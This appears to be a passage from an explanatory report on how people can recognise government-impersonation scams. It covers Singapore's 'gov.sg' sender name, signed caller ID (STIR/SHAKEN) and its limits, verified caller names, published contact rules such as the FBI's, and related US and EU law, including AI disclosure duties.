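Singapore's government agencies have sent text messages under the single name "gov.sg" since July 2024, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Issuance of Implementation Directives to Apple and Google* (2025). The name appears where the sender's number would normally be. Organisations enter the names they use in a national register, the SMS Sender ID Registry, which is meant to stop fraudsters from sending texts in a bank's name.

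Few people know what name a tax office or a health ministry would use in a text, but most can remember one name for the whole government. As long as only the government can send texts as "gov.sg", the name is strong evidence that a message is genuine, and the recipient doesn't have to judge the wording or look anything up. But a fraudster who broke into the system behind the name could pose as every agency at once.

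The register covers only SMS, the text service that phone companies run. Messages sent through Apple's iMessage, and some sent through Google Messages, bypass it, but phones list them beside ordinary texts. Agencies do not use "gov.sg" in these apps, but people might trust an account that did. In more than 120 cases, fraudsters have already copied other registered names there, including that of SingPost, the postal company.

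On 24 November 2025 the police ordered Apple and Google to close this gap by the end of the month. The companies must either stop accounts and group chats from showing names that imitate "gov.sg" or a government agency, or filter out their messages. They must also hide the profile names of unknown senders or make them less prominent than the phone number. A company that fails to comply without a reasonable excuse faces a fine of up to S$1 million, plus up to S$100,000 for each day it continues to offend after conviction. Both companies said they would comply.

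The order is less effective against fraudsters who don't need a false sender name. In the first half of 2026, police were still seeing iMessages that claimed to be from courier companies about undelivered parcels, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026). The messages came from overseas numbers or email addresses made of random characters, and linked to fake websites that collected card details. The sender's number or address gave reason for doubt, but a person expecting a parcel may read only the message.

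### False officials before and after gov.sg

In 2025, the first full year of the new sender name, reports of people posing as government officials rose 123.6%, according to The Online Citizen's *Scam cases in Singapore fall 27.6 per cent in first recorded decrease* (2026). Total scam cases fell from 51,501 to 37,308 in the same year. The figures for impersonation of officials improved in 2026.

| Period | Cases of government-official impersonation | Losses | Loss per case |
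|---|---|---|---|
| January to June 2025 | 1,772 | S$132.9 million | S$75,000 |
| January to June 2026 | 1,363 | S$90.8 million | S$66,600 |

Cases fell by 23%, compared with 14% for all scams, but probably remained well above their level when the sender name was new. If there were as many cases in the second half of 2025 as in the first, the 2024 total was about 1,600, or an average of 800 every six months, and the 2026 figure is about 70% higher than that average.

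The sender name could not have prevented most of these frauds, because they start with a call or WhatsApp message from someone claiming to work for a company. In 94% of the 2026 cases, the first impostor posed as an employee of a bank, another financial firm or a phone company and mentioned a suspicious card payment, a new phone line or an unpaid bill. When the victim denied knowing about it, the impostor transferred them to a "government official", who accused them of money laundering and told them to move their money to a "safety account" or, in many cases, to hand over cash and valuables for the investigation.

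Because the supposed company makes the call and then transfers it, the victim hears the official on the same line and has no government text or number to inspect. Between February and late April 2026, at least 98 people reported scammers posing as Ministry of Law officials, with losses of at least S$8.5 million (Andres, 2026, *At least US$6.6 million lost in Singapore since February to scammers*). Those scammers also started by posing as bank or telecom staff.

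#### Whether fraud moved elsewhere

Fraudsters adapted when Singapore closed off particular methods, for example by copying the SingPost name in messaging apps. In September 2025, the police ordered Meta to act against the impersonation of certain senior officeholders on Facebook. Scams using those people's identities declined, but fraudsters switched to impersonating people the order did not cover, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Issuance of Implementation Directive to Meta Under the Online Criminal Harms Act* (2026). A second order in January 2026 required Meta to strengthen its facial recognition checks.

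Scams of all kinds that began with a phone call fell by 49%, from 3,206 in the first half of 2025 to 1,631 in the first half of 2026, which does not suggest a general move to telephone calls. Much of that fall may be due to calls from scammers posing as friends, which fell by 699 cases. Scams that began on messaging platforms fell by only 2.0%. WhatsApp, Telegram and WeChat each saw a larger fall, so scams on the other messaging services either fell by less than 2.0% or rose. These totals cover every kind of scam, so they cannot show whether scammers posing as officials changed channels.

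The fraud figures also cannot show how much gov.sg contributed to the improvement in 2026. In the same six months the police cut off 47,500 mobile lines and 37,500 WhatsApp lines linked to scams, and courts had begun sentencing scammers to caning. The sender name should also help people believe genuine texts, which fraud figures do not measure. The government could measure this by comparing how many people acted on a routine text, such as a reminder to renew a licence, before and after July 2024.

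Singapore now plans to extend the idea to calls. In August 2026 the police said they would test a single number prefix for officers' calls later in the year, and the government said it would consider showing a caller name as well. A prefix is only useful if phone companies stop everyone else from displaying it. If fraudsters could spoof it, their calls would be more convincing than calls from an ordinary number, because the government would have taught people to trust the prefix.

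### How a phone company signs a call

Signed caller ID is meant to make such spoofing harder. American phone companies must use it on the parts of their networks that carry calls as internet traffic, under rules made by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecom regulator. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026) sets out the procedure, which for a call from a sheriff's office would work like this:

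1. The sheriff's phone company considers what it knows about its customer and the customer's right to use the number, and chooses a level, A, B or C.
2. It puts the number, the level and its own name into a short record and signs the record with a secret digital key.
3. It sends the record with the call, along with the location of a matching public key.
4. Any other companies that carry the call pass the record on.
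5. The recipient's phone company uses the public key to check the signature. If the signature is valid, the named company did make the statement and nobody has altered the number on the way.
6. The recipient's company can use the result to block or label calls, or pass it to the phone, which may show a green check mark.

Anyone can create a pair of keys, so the recipient's company also needs to know whose key it is using. A phone company must obtain a certificate that ties its key to its name. It gets a token from the organisation that administers the system, then presents the token to one of 11 approved certification authorities. Certificates expire, and the company has to present its token again to get a new one.

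The table combines the definitions of the three levels with figures from TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026). TransNexus sells call-signing software and collects its data from hundreds of phone companies that use it. The last column compares the odds that a call is not a robocall (an automated call) with the odds for all calls.

| Level | What the phone company states | Share of all calls received | Robocalls at this level | Odds multiplied by |
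|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | It put the call on the network, knows the customer and has verified the customer's link to the number | 33.8% | 1.6% | 2.0 |
| B | It put the call on the network and knows the customer, but has not verified the link to the number | 5.7% | 3.8% | 0.8 |
| C | It has no relationship with the caller, as when a call arrives from abroad, or cannot meet the conditions for A or B | 8.0% | 7.8% | 0.4 |

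Robocalls made up 3.2% of all calls, so the odds that a call was not a robocall were about 30:1 before considering its signature. An A-level signature doubled those odds to about 60:1. That is useful to software that sorts millions of calls, but it is far weaker evidence than the station's number in the invented example, which multiplied the odds by 19. Robocalls are also only a rough proxy for fraud, since some are lawful and many fake officers visit in person.

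### What a valid signature leaves out

An A-level signature is a phone company's statement about its own customer. The company does not listen to the call, and would sign it the same way whether the speaker was the sheriff, a visitor who had picked up the sheriff's phone or a voice clone. The FCC's *Ninth Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2025) acknowledges that even when call recipients have authentication information, it "often does not let them know who is calling".

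The signature is no evidence of the customer's honesty either, since a caller can lie from a number they have every right to use, as the Arizona researchers did. Some signatures are also wrong about the number. Lingo Telecom gave A-level signatures to 3,978 of the robocalls that imitated President Biden's voice in New Hampshire, although the calls displayed a spoofed number. It had accepted the customer's own assurance of a right to the numbers. The FCC's rulemaking papers contain further evidence from companies and trade groups:

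- The American Bankers Association examined 12,900 calls that falsely displayed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers. More than half carried an A-level or B-level signature. A B-level signature makes no claim about the number, so only the A-level ones were necessarily false.
- Transaction Network Services (TNS), a call analytics company, found that certain leading phone companies had given level A to about 8% of their calls from invalid numbers in the first half of 2025. For smaller companies the share was 57%.
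- Numeracle, a caller-identity company, reported that 48% of illegal calls carried level A.

Numeracle's figure is higher than the 33.8% of all calls that TransNexus found at level A. If both figures described the same traffic, calls signed at level A would be slightly more likely than average to be illegal. But the figures come from different companies and dates, and Numeracle may have counted only signed calls, so the comparison is only a reason not to treat level A as proof that a call is legitimate.

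The FCC thinks the main cause is that nobody has specified clearly enough what a phone company must do before it can choose each level. Customers often get a number from one company and make calls through another, which does not know directly whether they have a right to it. Punishment has also been rare. The body that governs the system told the FCC that it had permanently withdrawn tokens on its own initiative only from companies that failed to pay fees or supply revenue data.

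In August 2026, only 54.8% of calls arrived signed, and that was the highest share TransNexus had recorded. TNS (2025) found that 84% of traffic between the largest American phone companies was signed in the first half of 2025, but signing only works on internet-based networks, and some smaller companies still use older equipment. Two-thirds of all calls arrive without an A-level signature, so someone who distrusted every call without a check mark would turn away most honest callers, including many police officers.

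Mistakes in signing can also harm genuine callers, because phone companies use the levels when deciding which calls to block. Convo, which provides video relay calls for deaf people, told the FCC it feared its users' calls would receive level C and that phone companies would block them or mark them as spam.

### Showing a name as well as a number

A verified name would tell people more than a check mark. Many phones already show a name, but phone companies usually look it up in old databases that are often inaccurate and that some callers manipulate. A newer method, Rich Call Data, lets the caller's phone company send a name, a logo and the reason for the call inside the signed record.

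In October 2025 the FCC proposed requiring phone companies to send a verified caller name to the recipient's phone whenever they indicate that a call has an A-level signature. The caller's phone company would have to check that the name was accurate. The FCC also proposed telling people when a call came from abroad, which would help to expose someone in another country posing as a local sheriff.

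In May 2026 the verified name was still a proposal. That month the FCC proposed stricter conditions for each signature level and closer supervision of the bodies that issue certificates. In July its *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026) proposed ways to keep dishonest phone companies out of the register that companies must join before others may accept their calls. Keeping them out would make any given call more likely to be genuine.

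The name proposal would apply only when a phone company chooses to indicate an A-level signature, so a company could avoid the duty by showing neither the signature nor the name. A verified name would also identify the customer rather than the speaker. A fraudster could register a firm with an official-sounding name, much as the Arizona researchers displayed "W-2 Administration". A real sheriff's office would benefit more, provided that officers called through its system instead of their own mobiles.

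#### Official videos

An agency can similarly sign its videos by attaching a cryptographic record of who published the file and whether anyone has changed it since. This helps a journalist or a court confirm that a disputed recording is genuine, which makes it harder for an official to dismiss real footage as a deepfake. It does little for someone on a live call with a false officer. Most genuine clips carry no such record and people tend not to notice its absence, so few would have rejected the fake FBI video advertising a copy of the bureau's complaint site merely because it was unsigned.

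### Testing the request

A published contact rule covers only what a caller asks for, not the caller's voice, number or face. The FBI states in its notice of 17 September 2026 that police and government authorities never phone or text people "to demand any form of payment or to request personal or sensitive information". It adds that they never ask for payment by prepaid card, cryptocurrency or courier.

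Fraudsters can improve a voice or a uniform, but they still have to ask for money. People can therefore recognise the fraud by that request even after software has made every voice convincing, as long as real officials keep to the rule of never making it.

The invented city from the first section shows how much depends on that condition. Of the 1,000 people there who get a call from someone claiming to be a police officer, 800 get a genuine call and 200 get a fake one. Suppose that 190 of the fake callers demand money.

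| Real officers who demand money by phone | Real calls demanding money | Fake calls demanding money | Odds that such a call is fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 190 | Certain |
| 1% | 8 | 190 | 24:1 |
| 10% | 80 | 190 | 2.4:1 |

Better voice cloning would not change these figures, but they would change if officers carelessly broke the rule. If a tenth of real officers demanded money by phone, people who followed the rule would turn away 80 of them. Other people would learn that the rule has exceptions, and a fraudster could claim to be one.

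There is little evidence that such rules work. A specific rule seems to help people who remember it, judging by the reasons people in Arizona gave for doubting the false tax call and the effect of precise instructions in Figueiredo's experiment. The FBI issued an earlier warning about people impersonating officials in March 2022. Complaints have risen steeply since, though nobody knows how many there would have been without the warning.

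Fraudsters also disguise demands for money, for example as a transfer to a "safety account" or as "digital verification". A victim may not see either as a payment, so a rule against moving money for any reason would be harder to evade than a rule against payment. The FBI's wording also covers only telephone calls and texts, but the fraudsters who imitated Singapore's prime minister asked for money by email.

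### Agencies that break their own rules

The FBI's rule is much weaker on information than on money, because genuine officials do ask for personal information by phone. Anyone who applied the rule to New Haven's contact tracers would have hung up on them, and the FBI's own investigators can hardly discuss a complaint with a victim without asking about it.

The FBI notice contradicts itself. Further down, it advises people not to give personal information to anyone whose identity they have not verified, which would be unnecessary if genuine officials never asked for it. An agency would do better to publish an absolute rule about money, which its staff can keep, and to tell people to call back before they share information.

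Agencies can also weaken the public's defences by using automated voices. From March to August 2026, Singapore ran a trial called the National Simulated Scams Exercise, in which automated callers followed scripts close to those of real scammers who pose as officials. About 5,000 people had taken part by late August. The Singapore Police Force says they learnt practical steps to protect themselves, but attendance does not measure how well they would resist a real fraud, as the Lahore experiment showed.

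Such practice may still be worthwhile, since it gives people some experience of pressure, which a poster cannot. But a participant who later gets a call from a fake official could mistake it for another exercise and play along. An agency that uses synthetic voices for reminders creates a related problem, because it can no longer advise people to hang up on anything that sounds artificial. A rule about what callers may request avoids this problem, because an automated appointment reminder asks for no money and so complies with the rule whatever it sounds like.

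### What the law requires of callers

The FTC's rule on the impersonation of governments and businesses took effect in April 2024. It made it unlawful to pose as a government body or official in the course of trade, or to falsely claim a connection with one, and allowed the FTC to seek civil penalties and money for victims in federal court. For example, a debt collector must not imply that it works for the tax authority. The rule helps the FTC act against companies it can take to court, but callers in overseas scam centres were already breaking the law and have little reason to fear the rule.

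Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, covers whether a caller is an AI, not whether the caller is an official. Companies that supply AI systems designed to talk to people must ensure that those people know they are dealing with AI, according to the law firm CMS. They must also mark synthetic audio and video so that it can be detected, and systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply with this requirement. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

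The AI Act requires organisations that use AI to make deepfakes to label them. DLA Piper's *Deployer obligations under the AI Act* explains that a code of practice sets out how to do this, and that signing the code is voluntary but the duties are mandatory. Lawmakers postponed most of the Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, Ropes & Gray reports, but they did not change the substance of the transparency duties, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026).

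A European tax office whose AI system phones taxpayers has to ensure that they know it is an AI. This does not help them decide whether the call is genuine, because a fraudster's software could make the same announcement and a human impostor has no AI to disclose. Marking synthetic audio would help only if a phone company or handset checked for the mark, and if the mark survived both the phone line and any attempt by the fraudster to remove it.

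American law restricts synthetic voices on the telephone by requiring consent. It bans most robocalls to mobile phones unless the person has already agreed to them, according to Associated Press' *FCC Considers Allows Political Robocalls Before Midterms, Including AI-Created* (2026). Club for Growth, a conservative group, asked the FCC to exempt political calls that use artificial or recorded voices, with a cap on the number of calls and a way to opt out. The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026) lists an FCC commissioner and two advocacy groups among the opponents, and the request was still pending on 20 October. If the FCC granted it, people would hear more unsolicited synthetic voices from genuine campaigns, which would make a call like the false Biden message seem more ordinary.

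New opt-out rules for informational calls took effect on 25 November 2026. According to Wiley's *FCC Revises TCPA Rules for Informational Calls, Seeks Comment on Further Changes* (2026), callers may now choose a single way for people to withdraw consent, as long as they disclose it clearly. It can be a key press during the call, a standard word in reply to a text, or a website or phone number that the caller provides. Pressing a key was also the first thing the Arizona researchers' fake tax authority asked people to do. A person who gets used to stopping unwanted calls through a number the caller supplied is more likely to ring the number in a fraudster's message.
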